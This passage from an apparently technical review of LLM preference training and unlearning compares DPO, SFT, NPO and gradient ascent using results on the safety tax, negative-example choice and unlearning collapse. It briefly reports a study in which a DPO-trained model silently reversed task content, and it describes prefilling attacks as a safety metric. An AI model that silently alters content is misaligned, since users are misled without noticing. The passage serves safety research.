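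Scores for written answers also fell. A judge model rated answers to 500 difficult prompts, including mathematics and programming tasks, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.7 after SFT, 3.4 after DPO and 2.0 after SafeDPO. SafeDPO's rate of unsafe answers may therefore be low partly because its answers were too poor to help anyone, including someone with a harmful aim. The ratings combine all the tasks, so they don't show whether programming suffered more than other skills.

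Researchers call the loss a safety tax when it occurs in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained a model first to reason and then to be safe. The reasoning stage improved its problem-solving but made it less safe, and the safety stage restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce the tax. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. Others change the safety training examples, and one study found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safe answers contained shorter reasoning.

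*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the amount by which a model's reasoning score falls during safety training:

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

Here $J_r$ is the reasoning score, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after safety training. A negative $\Delta_r$ is a tax. For example, if the score falls from 70% to 64%, the tax is 6 points. This definition is useful for deciding whether a finished model is good enough, but it combines all the effects of safety training. For instance, examples with short answers could teach a model to reason less even if training never directly lowered the probability of anything.

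A benchmark score can also miss changes in how a model carries out a task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined whether models handle the content of a task faithfully or alter it to fit what they have learned to believe. On safety-related tasks, Tulu-3 70B was faithful in 90.9% of cases after SFT but only 36.3% after DPO. The share of cases in which it silently reversed the content rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, and the 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Users might not notice an altered answer as readily as they would a refusal.

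Tulu-3 is the largest model in these comparisons, so its result shows that a large change between SFT and DPO is possible in models much larger than those Razin and colleagues tested. But the result compares two stages of a full training process, and no version of the DPO stage without negative updates is available to isolate their effect. The preferred responses, rather than the negative updates, may have caused the change by teaching the model to correct content it classified as wrong.

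### Training with and without the negative term

The best way to measure the effect of negative updates is to train two copies of a model on the same preferred responses and penalize bad answers in only one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests, including requests followed by the opening words of a harmful answer. One version used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the refusals. Another, DOOR, added negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of harmful answers, but more weakly as they become less likely relative to the reference model.

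The refusals came from safety-trained models, and the harmful answers came from a copy deliberately made unsafe. Both versions were also trained on ordinary Alpaca instructions, and this part of the loss had four times the weight of the safety part. The table compares both versions with DPO. A prefilling attack supplies the start of a harmful answer and succeeds if the model continues it. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. All figures are percentages.

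| Model and training | Successful prefilling attacks | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 54.7 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 7.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT and NPO | 5.5 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 21.0 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 34.6 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT | 1.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT and NPO | 0.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
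| Gemma-2-2B, DPO | 6.0 | 47.8 | 43.8 |

Adding the negative term to SFT had only small side effects. HellaSwag accuracy rose by 0.1 points in Llama and fell by 0.9 in Gemma, while XSTest refusals rose by 1.1 and 0.7 points. The success rate of attacks that add an optimized string to the prompt fell from 14.3% to 9.3% in Llama and from 15.6% to 10.6% in Gemma. SFT alone had already lowered HellaSwag accuracy by 1.3 and 2.3 points, so most of the loss in these runs came from SFT rather than the negative term. The refusal rates start far above those in Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiment, so only the changes are worth comparing.

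DPO did worse than SFT on both models, with XSTest refusals 6.0 and 3.8 points higher. In Gemma, its HellaSwag accuracy was also 3.5 points lower. Zhao and colleagues also found that, after a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave safe tokens a lower probability than the original model did. Even so, prefilling attacks succeeded much less often than before training, so displacement again occurred alongside better safety.

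The gap between DPO and SFT can't be attributed entirely to the negative term, because DPO also changes the positive one. As the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer grows, DPO reduces the weight on both responses and so stops reinforcing the refusal, whereas SFT keeps raising its probability. DOOR keeps the full SFT term and lets only the push against the harmful answer fade. Its negative term does little harm to other abilities, but this result depends on the term's form and on continued training on refusals and ordinary instructions. A stronger penalty, or one used without that training, might do more harm.

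HellaSwag is a narrow test that doesn't require long reasoning or working code. There appears to be no comparison of how safety training with and without the negative term affects mathematics or programming ability.

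## How the choice of bad examples changes the damage

The same loss function can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the negative examples. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training two models with DPO on pairs of their own answers lowered their refusal rates, while training them on a filtered 5% of those pairs raised the rates.

A developer creating bad examples faces two opposite risks. If the model represents the bad answer much like the preferred one, training against the bad answer also lowers the probability of the preferred one. If the model already gives the bad answer a very low probability, training against it triggers the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on whatever output is already most likely.

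### Where negatives come from

Suppose the preferred response is "I can't help you forge a prescription". A developer can create a negative example with a small edit, changing "can't" to "can". The two answers have the same context at the edited word, so the positive update on "can't" offsets the squeezing that the update against "can" would cause. But the answers also share every later word, which can lower the preferred answer's probability, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment".

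In *deliberately corrupted text*, such as the same words in random order, nearly every token is unlikely. The good and bad answers also usually diverge from the first word, so the positive update offsets little of the squeezing.

Another model's output is usually fluent but contains wording that the trained model would rarely choose. A weaker model's answers also contain more mistakes and tend to be even less likely under the trained model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* measured this for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Under that model, programs written by a 0.5-billion-parameter model had an average log-probability of −0.38 per token, compared with −0.09 for its own samples. Over a 250-token program, the difference in log-probability adds up to more than 70.

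A model's own samples are therefore the least likely to cause squeezing. But they may closely resemble the preferred response, and if the model already refuses the forgery request, most of its samples will be refusals.

### Making the bad answer more likely first

Ren and Sutherland propose a counterintuitive remedy for squeezing, which is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. In the earlier four-token example, a step against the 0.01 token raised only the 0.70 token. Suppose SFT first raises the bad token from 0.01 to 0.50 and shrinks the other three in proportion, to 0.354, 0.101 and 0.045. Because the bad token now has a large share of the probability, the same step lowers it to 0.314 and raises all three of the others, to 0.521, 0.116 and 0.049.

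Squeezing could return once DPO has made the rejected response unlikely again, but by then DPO's update has less weight. DPO measures the margin between the preferred and rejected responses relative to the model at the end of SFT. If SFT raises a rejected response's log-probability from −130 to −90 and DPO lowers it back to −130, the margin grows by 40, assuming the preferred response's log-probability hasn't changed. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight on the update falls from 0.5 to 0.018.

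To test the remedy, Ren and Sutherland trained two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. They gave one copy two epochs of SFT on the preferred responses and the other two epochs on both the preferred and rejected responses. Both copies then had identical DPO training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model that had SFT on both responses.

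| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The size of the improvement depends on the judge, and Claude's 51.5% is too close to half to count as a difference. Ren and Sutherland left degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, out of the comparison. Ren reports that these were less common with the extra SFT, so the win rates may understate its benefit. But adding the rejected responses doubled the SFT data, and no comparison model was trained on the same amount of other text, so some of the improvement could have come from the additional training.

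Running SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO is also riskier in safety training. Ren and Sutherland point out that both responses in a pair are often reasonable, so making both more likely does little harm. But if the rejected response explains how to forge a prescription, SFT teaches the model to comply, and DPO must then reverse that. They did not test the method on harmful requests.

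### When a DPO step should raise a response

Whether a response counts as good or bad in DPO depends on what the dataset compares it with. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* expresses this as a theorem. Let $P_{\text{true}}(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ wins a comparison, averaged over the responses that the dataset pairs it with. Let $P_{\text{implied}}(y)$ be the same average according to the model, which gives $y$ a chance of $\sigma(\beta m)$ in a comparison where its margin over the other response is $m$. For a small DPO step,

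$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{true}}(y)-P_{\text{implied}}(y)$$

DPO makes a response more likely if its actual win rate in comparisons is higher than the win rate implied by the model, and less likely if it is lower. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so every implied win rate is 50%. Suppose a curt refusal wins 70% of its comparisons. The first step raises its probability. If its margins later grow to about 14, with $\beta$ at 0.1, its implied win rate reaches 80%, and further steps lower its probability.

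Whether training makes a response more or less likely can depend on which responses it is compared with. A curt refusal might be preferred in 90% of comparisons with harmful answers but in only 30% of comparisons with refusals that also suggest seeing a doctor. Training on the first set of comparisons would initially raise the refusal's probability, and training on the second would lower it.

The theorem can't account for likelihood displacement, however. In most datasets, a preferred response appears once and wins its only comparison. Its observed chance of winning is 100% and the implied chance is always lower, so the theorem predicts that every step makes the response more likely. The formula omits the effect of updates on other responses, including the inner product that causes gradient entanglement. The paper acknowledges that many preferred responses became less likely when a single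 step covered many pairs, and attributes this to similarities in meaning between responses.

The theorem still helps distinguish two reasons a response's probability might fall. The response may lose too many comparisons, in which case its probability should fall given the data, or the fall may be a side effect of updates on similar text. The paper's larger experiments improved the preferred responses but did not vary the source of the rejected ones, so they don't show which rejected responses are safest.

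### Easy negatives in image captioning

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, blame much of the instability in preference training on "easy negatives", bad answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. They trained a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, to write captions. The preferred response was the dataset's own caption, and GPT-4 made the negative by introducing a small error. They scored captions with BLEU and with CIDEr, a similar measure that gives more weight to informative words.

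After SFT, ordinary DPO lowered BLEU from 35.6 to 33.8 but raised CIDEr slightly, from 136.8 to 137.2. Zhang and colleagues developed a version of DPO that discards very easy negatives and reduces the weight of other unlikely ones. It scored 39.6 on BLEU and 142.6 on CIDEr. When they put the very easy negatives back, the scores fell to 36.1 and 137.4.

This is the most direct evidence that very unlikely negatives do harm, but it is puzzling because the reduced weights should already have weakened the effect of those negatives. Removing the weights while still discarding the easiest examples lowered CIDEr much less, to 141.5. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

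Zhang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's negatives with the model's own captions, generated with beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs. Ordinary DPO then did worse, with a BLEU score of 32.5 and a CIDEr score of 135.5. They attribute this to a larger share of easy negatives, because beam search often produces simple or repetitive captions. But captions found this way are likely, so they don't fit the paper's own definition of easy.

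A more plausible explanation is that many of these negatives were good captions. The procedure rejected any caption that was not identical to the dataset's own. If the dataset's caption was "A dog runs on the beach", training could penalize "A dog is running along the beach". The two captions are equally accurate, so the pair teaches the model nothing about accuracy.

### Rejected answers from smaller models

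*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* gives a cleaner comparison because every rejected answer is known to be wrong. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write programs, first with SFT on 75,752 correct programs by GPT-4o, then with one epoch of DPO on 24,248 other problems. In every DPO pair, the preferred response was a correct GPT-4o program and the rejected one failed at least one test. Only the source of the rejected programs varied.

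The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model on 5,000 new problems. The third column gives the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses during DPO, measured on 512 of the training prompts. The last two columns give the share of programs that worked when the model sampled at random (averaged over four attempts) and when it always chose the most likely token.

| Source of rejected programs | Log-probability per token before DPO | Change in preferred responses | Success, random sampling | Success, most likely tokens |
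|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| None (more SFT instead of DPO) | – | – | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | −0.38 | −6.7 | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −0.27 | −10.9 | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −0.29 | −10.2 | 62.6% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −0.22 | −8.8 | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| The 14-billion model before SFT | −0.23 | −8.2 | 59.6% | 62.0% |
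| The 14-billion model after SFT | −0.09 | −6.8 | 58.2% | 63.3% |

With random sampling, the model scored highest when the rejected programs came from smaller models and lowest when they were its own, which left it below its score before DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model fell further, from 55.6% to 52.7%. The 72-billion-parameter model's score barely changed with its own rejected programs (65.2% before DPO and 65.1% after), but rose to between 66.7% and 67.5% with those from smaller models.

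Preferred programs lost probability whichever source the bad examples came from, but the size of the loss did not predict how much training helped. Bad examples from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from the model being trained caused almost the same loss, yet the resulting success rates differed by more than four points. Most of this loss was probably harmless, since a programming problem has many correct solutions.

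After training on its own mistakes, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded more often when it chose the most likely tokens, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 72.4% to 73.7%. But it became less reliable when it sampled at random. Penalizing likely tokens should have roughly this effect, because it spreads probability over the alternatives, and many alternatives to a token in a program are wrong. The paper did not test this explanation.

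A model's own mistakes may often be near misses, which offer too little contrast with correct answers. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. A weak model's program might return the smallest number, while a stronger model's might return the largest but replace negative results with zero. Training against the weak model's program favours choosing the largest number, whereas training against the near miss favours only removing the unwanted zero, because the correct program also chooses the largest number.

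To test whether probability itself matters, the researchers generated eight wrong programs per problem from each of five sources. From each set of eight, they selected one program to which the 14-billion-parameter model assigned a relatively low probability, one to which it assigned a high probability and one at random. The three had to pass the same share of tests and have similar lengths. For every source, the low-probability programs gave results 0.5 to 1.3 points better than the high-probability ones.

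Probability doesn't fully explain the damage, though. The unlikely selection from the original 14-billion-parameter model had an average log-probability of −0.36 per token and led to a success rate of 59.9%. The likely selection from the 3-billion-parameter model was more probable, at −0.26, but led to a higher success rate of 62.7%. Some other difference between the sources must also matter.

Extremely unlikely text did not work best either. When the researchers replaced the rejected programs with gibberish of the same length, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.9%, the same as with more SFT and no negatives. It scored 62.0% with real programs paired with the wrong problems, and 61.7% when the tokens in those programs were shuffled. Part of the benefit therefore came from vocabulary typical of code, even when the program made no sense.

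DPO's fading weight may explain why training against gibberish did no measurable harm, despite the warning about squeezing, which seems to apply to such unlikely text. If the log-probability of a 250-token negative falls by only 0.2 per token, the margin grows by 50, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.007. The model can separate gibberish from a real program after very little training, so the push against the gibberish soon stops. These runs also had only about 95 updates and a low learning rate, whereas Ren and Sutherland trained for several epochs.

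Using rejected answers from smaller models had a less consistent advantage in mathematics. On the MATH-500 test, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 91.8% with its own rejected answers and between 91.5% and 92.7% with those from smaller Qwen models. None of the experiments involved safety training.

### The case for on-policy negatives

The usual advice is to sample negatives from the model being trained. This reduces squeezing because the changes to each token's logit average to zero. In the four-token example, the model samples the token with a probability of 0.70 in 70% of cases, and penalizing it lowers its logit by 0.30. In the other 30%, training penalizes another token and this one's logit rises by 0.70, so the average change is zero.

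*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* applies the general form of this result to whole answers. At the start of DPO, the gradients of random samples from the model average out to zero. In practice, developers penalize only the samples that a test or judge has marked as bad, so what remains after averaging pushes the model away from bad answers. The value of on-policy negatives therefore depends on that judgement. Ren notes that on-policy training usually needs a strong verifier, which brings back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid.

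The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs, but most of them contained two refusals, so the judgement between them usually had nothing to do with safety. The pushes also could not be expected to cancel, because they cancel only on average over many samples and the dataset had only one pair for each prompt.

On-policy sampling reduces one hazard, wasted updates on text the model would never write, but it can increase the other because it supplies negatives that closely resemble good answers. The captioning results also fit this. Zhang and colleagues recommend mainly on-policy negatives, yet even their improved version of DPO scored lower with the model's own captions (BLEU score 38.1) than with GPT-4's edits (39.6).

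Off-policy negatives can lead safety training to reward one model's style if that model writes all the refusals and another writes all the harmful answers. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* cites a 2025 study, *More Is Less*, which found that pairs from several models can lead safety training to rely on such superficial shortcuts. It also cites work in which the best mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs depended on the task.

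### What to check before training

The most important check is whether the two answers differ in the property that training is meant to change. For refusals, the developer can use a judge model to label both answers, then set aside pairs with the same label. This would have removed most of the pairs in the refusal experiment. A general preference score can't replace the label, because it may reflect tone or length. In the programming experiments, tests guaranteed that the answers in every pair differed in this way, and the preferred responses could lose probability without the model getting worse.

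A developer can compute the negative's current probability by running the model over the text once, but should check the least likely tokens as well as the per-token average. If 95 tokens of an answer are nearly certain and 5 have a log-probability of −10, the average is only about −0.5, even though squeezing could be severe at those 5 positions.

No single cutoff will suit every model and task. Zhang and colleagues halved the weight of a negative when its average log-probability was −3 per token, and reduced the weight further for less likely negatives. The real programs in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* had averages between about −0.1 and −0.7, and in that range less likely negatives worked better. The two findings are compatible because a negative can be too likely to provide much contrast or so unlikely that penalizing it does harm.

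The length-normalized CHES score is a better guide to how similar the two answers in a pair are than a count of shared words. A high score is most worrying when both answers have the same label. If one is a refusal and the other is harmful, a developer can try replacing the harmful answer with a differently worded one before discarding the prompt.

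## Unlearning by gradient ascent and how it destroys a model

Gradient ascent trains on bad text alone, so a developer can't limit the damage by choosing better pairs. Its main use is unlearning, which tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain text, called the forget set, such as private data, copyrighted books or hazardous technical knowledge. The ideal result is a *retrained model*, trained from the start on everything except the forget set, but retraining a large model after every deletion request would cost far too much. Gradient ascent is a much cheaper substitute.

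### Why ascent does not reverse training

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, which training had lowered, but it doesn't return the model to its earlier state by retracing the original steps. It starts from the finished model and follows the gradients from there. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that ascent sends the model along a new path and leaves its underlying representations largely intact.

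Ordinary training also takes smaller steps as the model learns, whereas ascent takes larger ones as the model forgets. Each ascent step lowers the logit of a token with probability $p$ by $\eta(1-p)$, which stays close to $\eta$ once the token is rare, however unlikely it becomes. After the model has effectively forgotten the token, another 1,000 steps would still lower its logit by nearly $1{,}000\eta$.

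Gradient ascent can raise the loss on the forget set without limit, whereas a model retrained without that set has only a moderate loss on it. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers about invented authors with the true answers using ROUGE-L, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. A Llama-2-7B model trained on facts about the authors scored 0.99. A model without that training still scored 0.41, probably because many answers repeat words from the question. Ascent should therefore stop near 0.41, but the loss doesn't show when the model has reached that point.

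*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) proved that in binary logistic regression, the model's distance from the original grows in proportion to the number of ascent steps. The proof assumes that the forget examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, so that raising the loss on one hardly affects the others. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) extends the analysis to the feedforward layers of a neural network, where both the weights and the gradients grow without bound under ascent.

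Gradient ascent can also damage a model because forget and retain data are usually related. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) considers forget sets chosen at random from the training data. A model retrained without such a set should do as well on it as on any other unseen data, so pushing performance below that level also damages performance on the test set. The paper shows that in logistic regression, the dependence between forget and retain data can make a model drift steadily further from the retrained one, even when ascent on the forget set alternates with ordinary training on the retain set.

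### The course of a collapse

The standard test of unlearning is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, so these authors appear in no model's pretraining data. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). They can also build the retrained model for comparison, because it needs only a short fine-tuning run on the remaining authors.

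TOFU has two main scores. *Model utility* combines performance on the remaining authors with knowledge of real authors and world facts. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one on the forget set. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, and Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A model passes more easily when only 1% of the authors are removed, because the 40 questions about them may be too few to reveal a difference that a larger sample would show.

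Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs. When they tried to make the model forget 5% of the authors, utility quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. Gibberish reveals nothing about those authors, but forget quality measures similarity to the retrained model, which answers the same questions in fluent sentences with wrong facts.

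When the task was to remove 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. When it was to remove 5% or 10%, forget quality never reached 0.05. A developer could stop a run at its peak, but Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied widely from case to case, with no clear pattern.

Short runs of gradient ascent don't always do much damage. In Pang and colleagues' experiment on the 1% task, gradient ascent lowered the utility of Llama-2-7B only from 0.624 to 0.599. But forget quality was 0.007, so by the usual standard the model had not forgotten the authors it was meant to forget.

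The squeezing effect may explain part of the collapse, because it concentrates probability on the token that is currently most likely. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that, after unlearning with several ascent-type methods, models answering questions about hazardous biology put nearly all the probability of the first token on a few candidates. But many of these were rare or irrelevant tokens, which are unlikely to have been the original model's top choices. Squeezing at a single position doesn't explain that, so changes to the shared parameters probably also contribute.

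### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a replacement for the ascent loss. It treats each forget text $y$ as the dispreferred response in a DPO pair that has no preferred response. Let $r$ be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, which here is the model before unlearning:

$$r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

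Dropping the preferred term from the DPO loss leaves $-\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)$. Since $-\log\sigma(-t)=\log(1+e^t)$, this equals $\log(1+r^\beta)$. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by $2/\beta$ to set the scale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss can't go below zero, whereas the ascent objective can fall forever. To see how hard it pushes, differentiate it with respect to the text's log-probability. The result is the weight

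$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

An NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by $w$. At the start of training, $r$ is 1, so $w$ is also 1 and the two methods make the same update. As the text becomes less likely, $w$ shrinks. If the text's log-probability has fallen by 100 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $r^\beta$ is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, and $w$ is about 0.00009.

| Fall in log-probability | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO, β = 0.1 |
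|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00009 |

A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fade more slowly. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the weight would still be 0.54 after a fall of 100. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Suppose that a full-strength step lowers a text's log-probability by 1. After 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 100, 1,000 and 10,000, while NPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 has lowered it by about 29, 53 and 76. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In the same logistic regression setting as before, they prove that the model's distance from its starting point under NPO grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

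NPO weights a text by how far its probability has fallen since unlearning began, while unlikelihood training weights a token by how likely it is now. NPO therefore starts at full strength even on a text that was already improbable, and squeezing is strong under these conditions. Shankar and colleagues describe a related failure in which the removed probability goes to paraphrases of the forgotten text, so the model no longer gives the exact answer but can still express the same fact in other words.

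In the TOFU experiments, NPO was much more stable than ascent, and its forget quality held steady after several epochs. With 5% of the authors to forget, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, only NPO with an added loss on the retain set made the model forget the authors while largely preserving its utility, and at 20% and 30% this was still the only method to pass. The resulting model answered forget questions fluently but with the wrong facts, much as a retrained model does.

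For larger forget sets, the result depended on tuning. When removing half of the authors, NPO with the retain loss reached a forget quality of only about 0.001 with standard settings. Zhang and colleagues then gave the retain loss five times the weight of the NPO loss for this case, and twelve times the weight for removing 90% of the authors. In both cases, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility exceeded 0.55. They describe this as the first effective unlearning of half or more of TOFU, but it required heavily weighted ordinary training on the remaining authors as well as NPO's fading weight.

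### Retain-set and KL terms

Most unlearning methods add a term to the loss that protects the model's other abilities. A *retain loss* is the usual SFT loss on texts that the model should keep, and gradient ascent combined with a retain loss is called Gradient Difference. A *KL term* compares the current model's predictions with the original model's on the retain texts. At each position it adds

$$\sum_v p^{\text{old}}_v\log\frac{p^{\text{old}}_v}{p^{\text{new}}_v}$$

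which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose that the original model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and that unlearning changes these to 0.70, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.28. If the first token is the correct one, the retain loss doesn't change. The KL term rises from 0 to 0.76, because it also counts the damage to the alternatives.

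A retain loss can improve forgetting as well as utility. When Zhang and colleagues used NPO to remove 10% of TOFU, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. Raising the weight to 5 increased utility further but reduced forget quality.

The retain loss can be indispensable on larger forget sets. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table shows how well the unlearned models answered questions about the texts they were supposed to keep, on a scale from 0 to 100. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO without a reference model.

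| Method | News, no retain loss | News, with retain loss | Books, no retain loss | Books, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 45.8 | 1.2 | 52.7 |
| Before unlearning | 54.6 | – | 69.4 | – |

Without the retain loss, NPO destroyed this knowledge as completely as gradient ascent did, so its fading weight is not enough to prevent collapse. Adding the retain loss preserved most of the knowledge on the news task but also reduced forgetting. NPO then scored 45.0 on questions about the articles it was supposed to forget, compared with 31.7 for the retrained model.

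An update that reduces the sum of several loss terms can still make one of them worse. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, trained Llama-3-8B to forget harmful answers using gradient ascent, a retain loss and a KL term. About 22% of the updates went against the KL term, and 20% against the forgetting objective.

Their own method, MOLLM, makes two changes. It chooses an update direction that should improve all three objectives, and it replaces the ascent loss with a bounded one of almost the same form as the unlikelihood loss. The table shows the results of undoing each change. The last column is a perplexity-like measure on the retain set (lower is better).

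| Loss on harmful answers | Update direction | Harmful answers | Perplexity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 79.2% | 1.75 |
| Gradient ascent | Weighted sum | 5.5% | 1.88 |
| Bounded (MOLLM) | Improves all three | 3.5% | 1.69 |
| Gradient ascent | Improves all three | 3.6% | 4.27 |
| Gradient ascent, lower learning rate | Improves all three | 5.1% | 1.92 |
| Bounded | Forgetting only | 3.4% | 5.08 |

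The rows with 1.69 and 4.27 differ mainly in the loss, so they are unusually direct evidence that the unbounded loss does harm. Every update in both runs pointed in a direction that should have helped the retain set, but such a direction is reliable only for small steps. Pan and colleagues attribute the damage to the large gradients that ascent produces. A lower learning rate removed most of the damage but left more harmful answers. The last row shows that a bounded loss doesn't prevent damage if the update ignores the retain set.

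Another approach is to control the relative strength of the two gradients. If the forget gradient is 25 times as long as the retain gradient, it dominates their sum. Normalized gradient difference, described by Shankar and colleagues, divides each gradient by its length before combining them. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, this gave 40% higher utility than ordinary gradient difference, with comparable forgetting.

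Retain-set and KL terms protect only what the retain texts represent. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) used NPO to make an agent forget particular sequences of actions. With retain data from other tasks, the agent's success rate on the target tasks fell from 91.5% to 1.2%, so it had lost almost all ability to do them. When the retain data included other ways of completing the same tasks, the success rate was 87.9%. Retain data are therefore most useful when they are close to the forget set, but such data are often the hardest to find.

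Multiple-choice tests can miss the loss of unprotected skills. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods and found that NPO and similar methods preserved performance on general multiple-choice questions about as well as methods that alter internal representations. NPO and similar methods did substantially worse than those methods on questions that required a written answer.

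### Repeated unlearning

Deletion requests arrive over time, so a developer may have to run unlearning many times. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested repeated unlearning with ten old books, including *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and *Pride and Prejudice*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all ten, then removed one book per round, training for one epoch each time. After each round they measured the model's accuracy on MMLU and its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a scale up to 10.

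| Round | MMLU, gradient ascent | MMLU, NPO | MMLU, Gradient Difference | MT-Bench, gradient ascent | MT-Bench, NPO | MT-Bench, Gradient Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

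Gradient ascent cut MMLU accuracy from 0.58 after the first round to 0.31 after the fifth. By the tenth round, accuracy was below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, but the model still scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, so it could evidently hold a conversation. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore have come from the model no longer choosing properly among the answer options. With Gradient Difference, MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 in the fourth round to 4.9 in the fifth.

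With NPO, MMLU accuracy fell gradually, by 0.04 over the first five rounds and 0.07 over the next five, even though Dou and colleagues had reduced the learning rate to a tenth. NPO's weight gives little protection against these accumulating losses because it fades separately for each text, so every new book starts with a weight near 1.

Mistral-7B collapsed under gradient ascent without an earlier drop in MMLU accuracy. After three rounds, accuracy was 0.61, the same as before unlearning, though the MT-Bench score had already dropped from 7.5 to 3.9. After the fourth round, both scores were zero. With NPO, both scores stayed close to their original values for all six rounds.

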